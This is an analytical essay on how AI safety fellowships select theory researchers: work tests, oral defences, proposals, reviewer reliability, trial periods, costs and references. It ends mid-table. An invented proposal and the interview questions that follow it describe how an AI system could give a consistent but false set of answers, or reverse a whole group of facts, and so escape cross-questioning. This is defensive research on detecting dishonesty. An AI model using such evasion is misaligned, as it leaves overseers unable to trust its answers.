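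Keeping the test ahead of new models would be harder for theory. Hume's simulator counts how many steps a program takes, which makes it easy to see whether a new model has beaten the test. A theory mentor would have to read the model's answers to an open question and judge whether each definition was any good, then do it again after every major release. Unusual questions should still help, so the overseer problem from the previous section is a poor choice, because the statistics behind it are so well known.

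### Supervised sessions, oral defences and prompt records

Many employers now supervise candidates' skills tests. Tom's Hardware's *Claude est devenu trop fort* reports an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the jobs site ZipRecruiter. In the information sector, 62.5% of firms required a formal skills test with the initial application, and about 70% of those had moved the test to supervised or in-person sessions.

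Warp, a startup that automates payroll, dropped its take-home test after candidates started submitting identical results. It now holds final interviews in person, which adds about $1,500–2,000 for each candidate from outside New York, according to *所有人都在作弊* ("Everyone is cheating") on the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that price, a theory stream could bring in ten finalists for $15,000–20,000, but flying in all 229 Theory applicants who reached mentors in the summer 2026 round would cost at least $340,000. Video calls are much cheaper but less secure. Elicit has caught candidates using AI to answer screening questions as they were asked.

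Supervision also limits the length of the task, so a supervised test can't show whether an applicant would return to a problem the next morning with a better definition of it.

An oral defence keeps the longer task and then checks whether the applicant understands the answer. The nearest example is in IT Brew's *How to test IT job candidates in the era of AI*. Larridin, a software company, gives candidates a problem, 90 minutes and $100–200 of AI credits, and then asks them to explain their choices.

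For a theory applicant, the interviewer could change one assumption and ask what follows. In the strong answer to the overseer problem, each plan had a 1% chance of being a trick, and the best number of plans was six. The interviewer might ask whether the best number would be ten times larger if tricks were ten times rarer.

When p, the chance that a plan is a trick, falls from 1% to 0.1%, the best number of plans rises from 6 to only 22. With n plans, one more honest plan adds about 1/n² to the value of the best one. But each added plan also has a chance p of being a trick, which would turn a value near 1 into −1, so this risk lowers the expected value by about 2p. The two effects balance when n is roughly 1/√(2p). An applicant who understood the original answer could probably work out at least that the number grows less than tenfold, while one who had pasted it in would struggle to.

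Questioning each of the 60 applicants to Demski's stream for 20 minutes would take 20 hours, so it makes sense to question only a shortlist. A good defence also doesn't show that an applicant could have come up with the idea, since someone who studied a model's answer for a day might understand it well enough to defend it very well. Like any interview, the method favours people who think well aloud.

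Asking applicants for a record of their prompts gives better evidence of where an idea came from. A mentor could see whether the applicant or the model proposed the definition, whether the applicant noticed a hidden assumption, and what they did when the model was confidently wrong. Platforms for interviewing programmers already offer this. CoderPad, which sells one, says that interviewers can review a candidate's prompts alongside the code.

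An applicant working at home can do the real thinking in one window and stage an impressive conversation with the model in another, so a transcript is much more trustworthy if it comes from a supervised session. Because transcripts can also be very long, a mentor might ask the applicant for a page on where the model went wrong and use the transcript only to check it.

There seem to be no published figures on how well any of these formats predicts research performance, theoretical or empirical. For a theory stream, the most sensible choice is probably a take-home task that allows AI, followed by an oral defence for shortlisted applicants. This format makes cheating mostly pointless and doesn't depend on an AI detector.

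### Whether unaided thinking is still worth testing

Employers disagree about this too. Financial Express' *Tech hiring split over use of AI tools in coding interviews* reports that Amazon bans AI in interviews, while Meta has tried coding rounds in which candidates can use several models. Intuit's teams in India use AI every day but restrict it in interviews, to see how candidates think for themselves. Gnani AI, a startup in Bengaluru, discourages AI use in interviews for junior roles and allows some for senior ones.

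The case for allowing AI is that fellows will have it throughout the programme. A test without it may reward skills that matter less than they used to, such as finding a proof quickly. Demski's formula for fit multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill, so a philosopher with 9 in philosophy and 1 in mathematics scores 9, well behind the 25 of someone with 5 in each. But if a model raised everyone's effective mathematics to 8, the philosopher would score 72 and the other applicant 40. An unaided mathematics test would then reject the better researcher.

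The case for unaided tests is that people may need some skill of their own to use a model's work. A philosopher who can't follow a proof may not notice that the model proved something slightly different from what they asked for. If AI raised the philosopher's effective mathematics only to 3, and the other applicant's to 8, the products would be 27 and 40, and the unaided test would have picked the stronger applicant. The philosopher would need about 4.5 in effective mathematics to match the other applicant's 40.

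The disagreement is largely about how much mathematics someone needs to supervise a machine that is better at it. Checking proofs may require less and less, since computers can check many of them. But no program can certify that a definition of trust captures what people care about, and a fluent model can make a bad definition sound natural. The ability to judge definitions is therefore still worth testing without AI. A mentor could spend half an hour of a supervised interview on this, showing the applicant two definitions written by a model and asking which one they would build on and why.

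## Asking for a research proposal

Most work tests don't show whether an applicant can find a research question, because the mentor chooses it. A research proposal leaves that choice to the applicant. A reader can judge from a theorist's proposal whether the problem matters and might be solvable, whether the applicant sees how the idea could fail, and whether they know what to try first.

A reader can't judge from a proposal whether the applicant would make progress, because most first ideas in conceptual research fail and the proposal is written before that happens. The format also suits empirical applicants better. An experimenter can list the models, datasets and measurements for every week of a project, but a theorist who could describe week six that precisely would already have solved most of the problem. A reader also can't tell whether the idea came from the applicant, a supervisor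 or an AI model.

### What programmes ask for

PIBBSS doesn't expect applicants to arrive with a project. For its winter 2026 round, applicants sent a CV, a personal statement of 600–800 words and optional work samples. Those who advanced developed a proposal over up to three rounds of interviews. In an earlier version of the process, PIBBSS used written proposals as work trials before any interviews, and alumni and mentors helped read them.

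The newer order, with the interview first, suits a programme that recruits from other fields, since an evolutionary biologist is unlikely to know which alignment problems are open before talking to someone who works on them. It also lets interviewers see how an applicant's idea changes. But the more interviewers help, the harder it is to tell whose idea it was, so they should write down who suggested what. Dovetail also interviews first, then pays applicants to write a proposal.

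At MATS, whether applicants are asked to write a research proposal depends on the mentor. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes a work test from a mentor whose stream yeedrag hadn't applied to. The test was to write a research proposal, which took about three hours and didn't lead to an offer.

Funders of independent research rely more heavily on proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, supports many people who have just left a fellowship, and MATS based its research-plan assignment on the fund's application form. According to Rocket and colleagues, fellows had to describe the AI risk their project addressed, explain how the project would reduce it, and set out a plan of work. The fund later supported 30 of the 42 fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort who applied for funding to continue their projects.

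For longer independent projects, applicants need a record of past work as well as a good plan. The MATS Residency, which supports up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months each, is only for people with a substantial body of work, though that work can be unpublished or confidential. Shortlisted candidates then have an interview or a paid work test.

### MATS's research-plan scores

The closest evidence from an alignment fellowship comes from research plans that fellows submitted halfway through the research phase in winter 2023–24. Ten MATS alumni marked the plans out of 100, with 20 marks for the risk, 40 for how the project would reduce it, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs (Rocket and colleagues). The median total was 76.

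In the three later cohorts with data, plan scores correlated only weakly with mentor evaluations (about 0.13 when the cohorts are pooled, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.25) and almost not at all with publication (about 0.02). MATS describes the correlation with mentor evaluations as decreasing, but each cohort had only 72 to 98 fellows, so the drop from 0.23 to 0.06 could easily be chance.

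Fellows already in the programme wrote these plans, so the figures don't transfer directly to admissions. In winter 2023–24, mentors usually shaped their fellows' projects and sometimes assigned the topic, and staff ran a workshop on writing the plan. A fellow's plan therefore gives less evidence of their own choice of problem than an applicant's proposal would. Applicants also differ from one another much more than fellows do. Suppose plan scores correlated at 0.33 with later performance across the whole applicant pool, the figure Sackett and colleagues give for work samples. If MATS had admitted the top 5% on exactly the quality the plans measure, the correlation among fellows would have fallen to about 0.13. MATS selected on other things, so the correlation probably shrank less, but these results can't rule out that proposals are a fairly useful admissions test.

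The markers were MATS alumni with a written rubric, reading plans by people who had already spent weeks on the problem, and their marks were still a weak guide to whose research mentors would rate highly. Admissions reviewers probably wouldn't do much better with strangers' plans for work not yet begun. Mentor evaluations are themselves mostly one overall impression, and MATS is right to warn against substituting plan scores for them. There is no separate figure for theory, since most fellows are empirical researchers.

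### Whether reviewers agree

Science funders have far more data. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, apparently for the average of all the reviewers of an application. Researchers commonly call 0.75 good. Earlier studies put the reliability of a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, so reaching 0.75 would take between 6 and 15 reviewers. A fellowship might manage three, which would give a reliability of 0.51 if a single reviewer's were 0.26, the figure from the Austrian Science Fund.

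Replacing eccentric reviewers wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers. They attributed about 24% to the applications, some of which divide people more than others, and couldn't identify a source for 55%. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring small improvements.

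The Austrian study found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences, which is mildly encouraging for theory. Arguments may be no harder to mark than experiments, at least at the proposal stage, when the experiments have not yet produced results.

Fellowships mostly need to separate good proposals from very good ones, which is the hardest distinction to make. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) reports a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recruited 43 oncologists to sit on four panels and gave them 25 real applications, 16 of which had won funding on the first attempt. The panels couldn't tell the best applications from the rest.

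*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* supports the same conclusion. Pairs of reviewers made the same funding recommendation for 81–82% of the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. However, low pass rates alone may explain much of this gap. If each reviewer independently passed a random fifth of applications, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the passes.

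Not every funder has this problem. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement between the experts, usually three per proposal, who assess applications to a large European Union scheme. But reviewers can give similar scores without reliably distinguishing between proposals. Two reviewers who score every proposal between 85 and 90 will never differ by more than five points, even if they rank the proposals completely differently. The paper itself suggests that the high quality of the proposals may explain some of the agreement.

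How a programme combines reviewers' scores also matters. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funders usually average the scores, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. A safe proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 7 beats an unusual one with 10, 8 and 2 on average, but a theory stream looking for unusual thinkers might well prefer the second. Fellowships that let each mentor choose partly avoid this problem, because an applicant needs only one mentor who likes the idea.

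### Whether scores predict results

Two analyses of the same NIH grants seem to disagree about whether reviewers' scores predict how well the research turns out. The original analysis, from 2015, covered more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants in the same field and year, those scored one standard deviation worse led to about 15% fewer citations, even after the researchers controlled for each applicant's publications, past grants and institution. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have got from a CV.

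In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then looked only at the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. The scores explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. They predicted whether a grant's papers would get more citations than the median with an AUC of 0.54. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

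These results conflict less than they appear to. In the original analysis, the average grant's papers had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of 291 is 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.08 explains less than 1% of the variance. So a better score can go with noticeably more citations on average and still be nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will do. Both analyses also found that the very best scores had some predictive value. They differ mainly on the scores just below those, which Fang and colleagues found hardly distinguished one grant from another.

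A difference of 15% matters to an agency that spends billions, but a fellowship that chose the top tenth of applicants on a measure with a correlation of 0.08 would gain about 0.14 standard deviations in average performance, compared with 0.58 for a typical work sample. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for fellowships, because NIH applicants are established scientists, the data include only grants that won funding, and citations are a noisy measure of quality. Fang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among the top 20%. For a fellowship, a half-hour conversation with each of those applicants seems better than a lottery, because it takes little time and provides new evidence.

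### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Grant studies don't separate the idea from the person who carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 generated by an AI system, which reviewers had already rated as written proposals. They then randomly assigned each idea to an experienced researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers rated the results without knowing where the idea came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

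| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones as proposals but slightly lower once they were carried out, though the later difference could be chance. The human averages barely changed, except for the overall score, but this doesn't show that reviewers can judge human ideas well, because individual ideas can change places while the average stays the same. Si and colleagues found that ratings before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

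Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers who saw the finished projects complained about missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that hadn't helped. Some ideas had also won credit for planned work that was never done. Reviewers were impressed by one AI idea's planned study of native speakers, but the researcher who carried out the project replaced the study with an automatic evaluation.

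All 43 ideas were about ways of prompting language models, which is far from theoretical work. The researchers also had to keep the central idea they were given, whereas a fellow can drop a bad idea in week two and find a better one. Someone whose proposal turns out to be wrong can therefore still be a good choice for a fellowship. But if experienced reviewers can't tell from a page which ideas will work, they can't mark an applicant's choice of idea very reliably.

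Testing these empirical ideas took about 100 hours each, but a theorist can often work out the simplest case of an idea in an afternoon. A programme can ask for that case as part of the proposal, and so see a little of how the applicant carries out an idea.

### A proposal, its marks and the follow-up

Suppose an applicant for a ten-week theory fellowship sends this invented proposal:

> People will increasingly ask AI systems questions whose answers nobody can check. They could ask many related questions and look for contradictions. I want to find out when consistent answers show that a system is telling the truth. In the simplest case, there are 20 yes-or-no facts and 12 rules of the form "exactly one of these two is true", none of which follows from the others. Each rule halves the number of possible sets of answers, so 2⁸ = 256 sets break no rule, and only one of them is true. A system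 could choose one of the 255 false sets, and cross-questioning would not expose it. To catch this, people would have to know some of the answers already, and eight should be enough. I would spend weeks 1–3 extending this to general rules, weeks 4–7 allowing rules that hold only most of the time, and weeks 8–10 writing up the results.

MATS gave 40% of its marks for planned activities and outputs. A theorist's timetable is mostly guesswork, so this scheme gives it 10%.

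| Criterion | Available | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of problem | 30 | 25 |
| How the idea could fail | 30 | 20 |
| First step | 30 | 24 |
| Timetable | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 74 |

The problem is important and small enough to start on. The proposal loses five marks because it treats truth and honesty as the same thing, although an honest system can be mistaken. The applicant deserves credit for noticing the consistent false story without prompting, but the claim about eight known facts is wrong as it stands. The calculation in the first step is correct, though these rules are unusually simple. The phrase "general rules" in the timetable could mean almost anything.

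A programme shouldn't rely too heavily on the total. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 and three markers have a combined reliability of 0.51, the typical error in an average mark is about 7 points. A proposal with 68 might easily be better than this one. Marks like these are good enough for deciding whom to interview.

The interviewer could begin with the proposal's mistake by asking whether the system can still lie if people already know 15 of the 20 facts. It can, because the 12 rules link the facts into eight separate groups, and a known fact settles only the other facts in its own group. If the five unknown facts form a group of their own, the system can reverse all five answers without breaking a rule. An applicant who trusts the proposal will say the system can't lie, because 15 is more than eight. But people need to know at least one fact in every group, and how many they know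 in total hardly matters. A very good applicant might add that the facts nobody can check may well be linked only to one another, in which case the method fails on the facts people need it for.

A harder next question could be what happens if each rule holds only 95% of the time. An honest system would then break at least one of the 12 rules 46% of the time, so people would have to tolerate a few contradictions. That lets the system lie about any fact with only one rule attached, because the lie adds at most one contradiction. The applicant might suggest adding more rules within each group so that a small lie breaks several at once, which is also how engineers detect errors in messages. This would help, but the system could still reverse a whole group, since that breaks no more rules than telling the truth.

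Few applicants would get through all of this in half an hour, and they don't need to. The interviewer mainly wants to see whether they keep defending the eight-fact claim or replace it with a better condition. The interviewer could also ask what result in the first two weeks would make them abandon the project.

Applicants should know beforehand that the interviewer will ask about their research proposal. yeedrag also applied to Astra, another AI safety fellowship, where an interviewer from Google DeepMind asked about a research proposal mentioned in the application. yeedrag hadn't thought about it in a while and felt the interview had gone badly, though Astra made an offer. A day's notice would let applicants reread their proposals so that the interview doesn't test their memory.

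## Running a trial period

In a trial period, a programme takes on more people than it has places for, gives them a few weeks of real or practice research, and keeps only some of them. This is expensive, but most of MATS's interviewees thought it took weeks of conversation to recognise a Connector, and a trial period comes closest to providing that.

### Neel Nanda's stream

The best-documented trial at an alignment fellowship is in Neel Nanda's empirical stream at MATS. Applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. About 32 of them then join a paid five-week online phase. They spend the first three weeks studying part-time, through small projects, papers and talks, and the last two working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then picks about eight, based largely on how they did in the sprint, for a twelve-week programme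 in which each pair writes a paper.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave an application deadline of 23 December 2025. The online phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, decisions were due in mid-March, and the main programme ran from 1 June to 21 August. MATS closed applications to its other streams on 18 January, so trainees who wanted a fallback had to apply for one before the trial began.

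The trial seems good at finding capable people with little on their CVs. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience in the area, and almost all fellows in recent cohorts have published a conference paper as joint first author. But many of the people Nanda turned down also did well. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. MATS's *Summer 2026* says another mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. This makes efficient use of the trial because several mentors can assess applicants from the same five weeks of work.

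### What the trainees' rankings show

The 14 Nanda trainees who failed the composite screen were among 23 in the general pool for summer 2026. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also reports how the other nine did.

| | Trainees | Average composite | Ranked by a stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the composite screen | 9 | 2.87 | 5 (56%) |
| Failed it | 14 | 2.12 | 8 (57%) |

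Both groups were ranked at a far higher rate than empirical applicants overall, of whom 19% were ranked after reaching mentors. Among the trainees, passing the composite screen made no visible difference, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ greatly.

The figures don't establish that the trial found eight good researchers whom the composite had missed, because the rankings could come from any stream, including Nanda's own. If Nanda ranked the trainees who did best in the sprint, the figures show only that Nanda's two judgments agreed. Other streams probably ranked some of them too, since 13 were ranked and Nanda takes only about eight, but mentors in those streams may have been impressed by the training itself. The trainees may also have improved after applying, since MATS based the composite on applications due two weeks before the trial started, and mentors probably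 drew up their lists during or after it.

MATS concludes the opposite, that the composite correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. This is circular, because being below the bar just means having a low composite. The text also gives the bar as 0.00, which can't be right if a group that averaged 2.12 failed.

The two methods disagree about these people, and we can't tell from the data which was right. Comparing both with Nanda's own ranking, as MATS suggests, would only measure the disagreement more precisely. To settle it, MATS would need ratings of the trainees' later research from someone who knew neither their composites nor their sprint results. Even if all 13 ranked trainees had become fellows, the gap between the eight and the five would have to be about 1.25 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. MATS rightly warns against reading much into a sample this small.

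### Judging five weeks without a result

Two weeks is enough for Nanda's sprint because many experiments on existing models take hours or days. Theorists are slower to get started. Dovetail allows six weeks for learning the basics, which is longer than Nanda's whole trial. MATS says fellows in the London theory stream on heuristic explanations try several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week. On that timetable, a five-week trial leaves two or three weeks for the chosen problem.

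Assessors of a conceptual trial must therefore judge how a participant's thinking develops. The invented log below covers a participant's five weeks of work on the question of when a system has a goal.

| Week | "The system has goal G" if... | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | its behaviour gets the top score on G | Every behaviour does, for a G that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to all others |
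| 2 | the same holds, and G is simple to describe | A rock gets the top score on "stay where you are" |
| 3 | it reaches G from many starting points | A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom |
| 5 | it reaches G from many starting points, even when it first has to move away from G | A particle wandering at random in a closed maze eventually finds the exit |

Each definition excludes the previous counterexample for a reason that applies to other cases too, although the participant has no theorem and the last definition is still wrong. For example, a ball never climbs a ridge to reach lower ground beyond it, while a person trying to leave a building will walk away from the exit to get round a wall. The random particle also suggests what to try next, such as requiring the system to reach G much faster than chance.

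Another participant might adopt the week 1 definition and prove three theorems about it without noticing that the definition covers everything. An assessor who counts results would choose that person.

The log can also show how someone uses criticism. If an assessor raised the ball in the bowl as a counterexample, a weak response would be to add "and the system is not a ball" to the definition, or to argue that balls do have goals without accepting what follows from that. The participant in the log instead asked what the ball lacked. To compare people fairly, a programme could give every participant one serious written objection in week 3 and have someone else mark the drafts from before and after it.

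Assessors shouldn't simply reward changes of mind. Participants who know that abandoning definitions counts in their favour can invent bad ones to abandon. Some good ideas look wrong for months, so a short trial will favour people whose ideas fail quickly. Nanda's pairs would also be a problem in a conceptual trial, because two theorists who have talked all week may not know who had which idea, whereas two experimenters can often say who wrote which code. Participants should probably work alone for at least part of the trial.

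### Refine

Refine was an attempt to develop new conceptual researchers. The London AI company Conjecture hosted it for five participants from August to October 2022. It ended with an assessment and help finding funding or a job, but it wasn't strictly a trial because nobody had to leave partway through.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes a programme that began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science. Participants then spent ten weeks proposing ideas and discussing each one with the organiser, looking at what it assumed, where it failed and what was interesting about the mistake. If they saw no good way to improve an idea, or it wasn't relevant enough, they dropped it, wrote about it and started on another. Otherwise they followed the new directions from the discussion. A selection trial could copy this almost unchanged, because the write-ups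 of dropped ideas would give assessors the record of abandoned approaches they need.

Five established researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, agreed beforehand to look at the output of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

Refine was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser scored it zero out of five by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically new ones, and a third was still developing theirs. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

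The standard was very demanding for three months' work. If each participant had a 10% chance of meeting it, which seems generous, all five would fail 59% of the time. Zero successes out of five is even compatible with a true success rate of about 45%. By softer measures the programme did reasonably well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Several researchers said the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though some participants already worked in the field and other researchers were more critical. Tamsin Leake, one of the five, later founded Orthogonal, an organisation for conceptual alignment research, which an assessor in November 2022 could hardly have counted.

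The organiser also thought selection could have been better. Refine had advertised mainly to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and so attracted similar people. Conjecture should also have selected more strongly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment straight away, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and being able to make mistakes and update. Every participant needed to improve on at least one. Applicants can be asked about the first on a form, and an interview gives some evidence on the last two. The ability to cope with months of independent work seems hard to test except by watching someone try it.

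Refine's organiser thought that constant judgement was corrosive, and decided to judge people during selection and afterwards but not while the programme was running. Nanda also warns that some people find the competition in the online phase very stressful. Such pressure probably matters more for conceptual work, because someone who expects to be marked each week has a good reason to pick a safe problem. A programme that needs to judge participants could have one person mentor them and another assess them using only the final write-up and any drafts they choose to submit.

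### Summer programmes and longer trials

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, had tried a shorter programme. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, 2015) announced a free three-week summer programme to improve people's ability to do technical alignment research, which it would run for MIRI if it found at least 14 good participants. The fifth edition, in August 2019, lasted about two weeks. MIRI (2019) described it as a programme for mathematicians and programmers that included several days of research on open questions alongside MIRI staff. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter*, fellows spent some of their time following their own interests and confusions, and practised blogging as a way to develop research ideas.

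These programmes were mainly for training, but they also let MIRI see how participants thought. The *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that MIRI was hiring two researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, thanks to its fundraiser and summer workshop series. This suggests short, intense workshops helped with hiring, though it isn't evidence about the fellows programme. There seem to be no published figures comparing the fellows' later research with what staff thought of them at the time.

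The format is still in use. AFFINE, an alignment seminar that held its first retreat in 2026, relied heavily on participants teaching one another. After two weeks of arguing with one another, participants may know better than the staff which of them have good ideas, so a residential trial could ask them to name the people they learned most from.

The Alignment Research Center observes people for much longer through its MATS stream. According to MATS, most fellows there work on several projects and some have more than one mentor. That makes it easier to tell a weak researcher from a good one who started with a bad problem than it would be after two weeks on a single question.

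### The extension as a second selection

The MATS programme is in a sense a trial period, because fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. To get one, they need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS says that about 80% of fellows who applied for the extension in recent cohorts were accepted.

Few fellows decide against applying for the extension. MATS says roughly 75% of fellows continue into it. If that figure and the acceptance rate of about 80% describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply. In a cohort of 120, about 112 would apply, 90 would continue and 22 would be turned down.

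A filter this loose can't raise the average much. Even if mentors could measure ability perfectly, dropping the bottom fifth would raise the average of those who remained by 0.35 standard deviations, while keeping only the top quarter, as Nanda does, would raise it by 1.27. Mentors' endorsements are probably a weak filter too. In summer 2023, MATS found that mentors rated their enthusiasm for a scholar continuing at 7 out of 10 or more for 94% of scholars. MATS also used to require fellows to secure outside funding, so they had to convince a funder with no personal tie to them. MATS now arranges the money itself, which spares fellows a grant application in the middle of their research but removes an independent opinion.

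The 2024 extension had 36 scholars, and MATS reports that 75% of them published results in some form, including forum posts and code. Without figures for similar scholars who didn't continue, we can't tell how much of this was due to selection and how much to four more months of work.

For theorists, the extra time is probably worth more than the filtering. One reason MATS gave for launching its longer Residency was that foundational problems often take years. But the requirement for a strong project could work against theorists. Someone who spent ten weeks discovering that a promising definition could not work may have no project and still be the best researcher in the stream. Theory mentors should be able to endorse that person based on the abandoned work and let them start the extension with a new question.

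### What a trial costs

According to an older MATS page, a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, offered fellows $1,200 a week, or $14,400 for the twelve-week main programme. It offered a prorated $4,200 for completing Nanda's five-week phase, though another answer on the same page gives $4,800 for those who didn't go further. The $4,200 is 3.5 weeks' pay, which fits three weeks at half-time and two at full-time. The stipend has since risen to $1,600 a week, so the same trial would now cost $5,600 per person.

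The table assumes that a theory programme runs this trial for 32 people, each person talks with a mentor for half an hour every week, and two experts each spend an hour on every final write-up. Experts' time costs $150 an hour, as before.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stipends | 32 people at $5,600 | $179,200 |
| Weekly conversations | 80 hours | $12,000 |
| Marking | 64 hours | $9,600 |
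| Total | | $200,800 |

Filling eight places through the trial costs $25,100 for each person chosen, which is more than the $19,200 stipend for the main programme. A theory stream with three places could try out 12 people for about $75,000, which is about the same cost per place.

Half an hour a week is little time to judge how someone thinks. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center get at least an hour a week with their mentor, and two or three is common. At two hours each, 32 participants would take up 64 hours a week, more than one person could manage. That is probably why Nanda's online phase is so self-directed. A trial of conceptual research ability needs fewer participants or several mentors.

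Whether a trial is worth the money depends on how much better it predicts performance than a good interview, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose that among the 32 people, interviews correlate at 0.3 with later research quality and the trial at 0.5. Picking the top quarter by interview would then raise average quality by 0.38 standard deviations, and picking them by trial would raise it by 0.64. The extra quarter of a standard deviation is a modest return on $25,100 per place if theorists differ only moderately in what they achieve, but it could be a bargain if a few of them account for most of the impact, as Rocket and colleagues believed. The 24 people who don't get a place also gain something. The median participant in Nanda's online phase rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

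### Who can't take part

The budget doesn't include the time applicants spend on the unpaid application task. If 320 people each spend 14 hours on it, they work 4,480 hours in total, the same as all 32 trainees combined during the paid phase. Nanda tries to make the task useful to applicants whether or not they are accepted, and some unsuccessful applicants have said they enjoyed it. But someone with two jobs or young children may not have 14 free hours.

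The paid phase also excludes some people. An employee has to take two weeks off for the sprint, with about a one in four chance of a place. In 2026, the whole phase fell during term at most universities. In the August 2025 round, most of Nanda's events were between 5 and 8 pm UK time. In February, that is 1 to 4 am in Singapore. Nanda says people can do well without attending, but the events are also a chance to find a partner for the sprint.

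Stipends help only if they arrive in time and cover the rent. In a survey of its alumni, MATS found that 30% would have taken part without any stipend. That figure is a poor guide to what applicants need, because people who couldn't afford the programme never became alumni. For Refine, Conjecture offered about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, which is more than an online trial needs to offer. But participants had to move abroad for three months, which is difficult for anyone with a family or a lease.

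Conceptual trials could avoid some of these problems because theorists don't need a lab or a shared codebase. A programme could spread the same 140 hours over twelve weeks, at just under 12 hours a week, so that participants could keep their jobs. They would also have more time to notice that a definition was wrong. The total stipend would stay the same, but the programme would have to start selecting almost two months earlier.

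## References, referrals and earlier collaboration

A trial period can show a mentor how someone does research, but it takes a lot of time and effort. Sometimes the mentor already knows, or can quickly ask someone who does.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme, pays $200 to anyone who refers a candidate it accepts. Its *Referral Form* makes it optional to explain why you recommend the person. This is a reasonable way to find applicants, but selectors learn very little about them from it.

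A reference is an account of the applicant's work by someone the applicant chose. A mentor who has supervised the applicant, or spent weeks arguing with them about a problem, knows their work directly and doesn't need a reference.

Working with an applicant should provide the best evidence of their conceptual ability, because much of that evidence never reaches a finished paper. A collaborator knows who proposed a definition, who noticed that it was too broad, and what happened next. A referee may know this too, but the mentor still has to work out what that referee means by "brilliant".

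Suppose supervisors' private judgements of people they have worked with correlate at 0.5 with later research quality. Some supervisors mark more generously than others, and if their generosity varies as much as their judgements of applicants do, their marks will correlate at only 0.35 with later quality. A mentor who knows how a supervisor usually marks can correct for this and bring the correlation back to about 0.5.

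In its late-2025 interviews, MATS found that the dominant hiring signal for AI safety employers was direct collaboration, backed by a reference from someone whose standards the employer knew. Employers considered this more informative than credentials, interviews or publications, largely because they had too few senior people to supervise a poor hire. They saw little value in generic academic recommendations, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

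The interviews show what employers trust, but not whether they hire better people as a result. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because a fellowship supplies this kind of evidence. And a mentor who has worked with a candidate may still overrate them because they share a research agenda, or judge them on one lucky project.

### Referees from AI safety organisations

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the referees of summer 2026 applicants by where they worked. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the other applicants. But that second group includes 412 people with no categorised referee, only 3 of whom were ranked. Many of them had probably dropped out or been rejected before completing a full application. Excluding all 412 raises the 7.2% to 8.9%.

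The table makes the same correction for other kinds of referee. It also gives mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in the previous cohort, from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*

| Where a referee works | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, others with a referee | Mentor rating, with | Mentor rating, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
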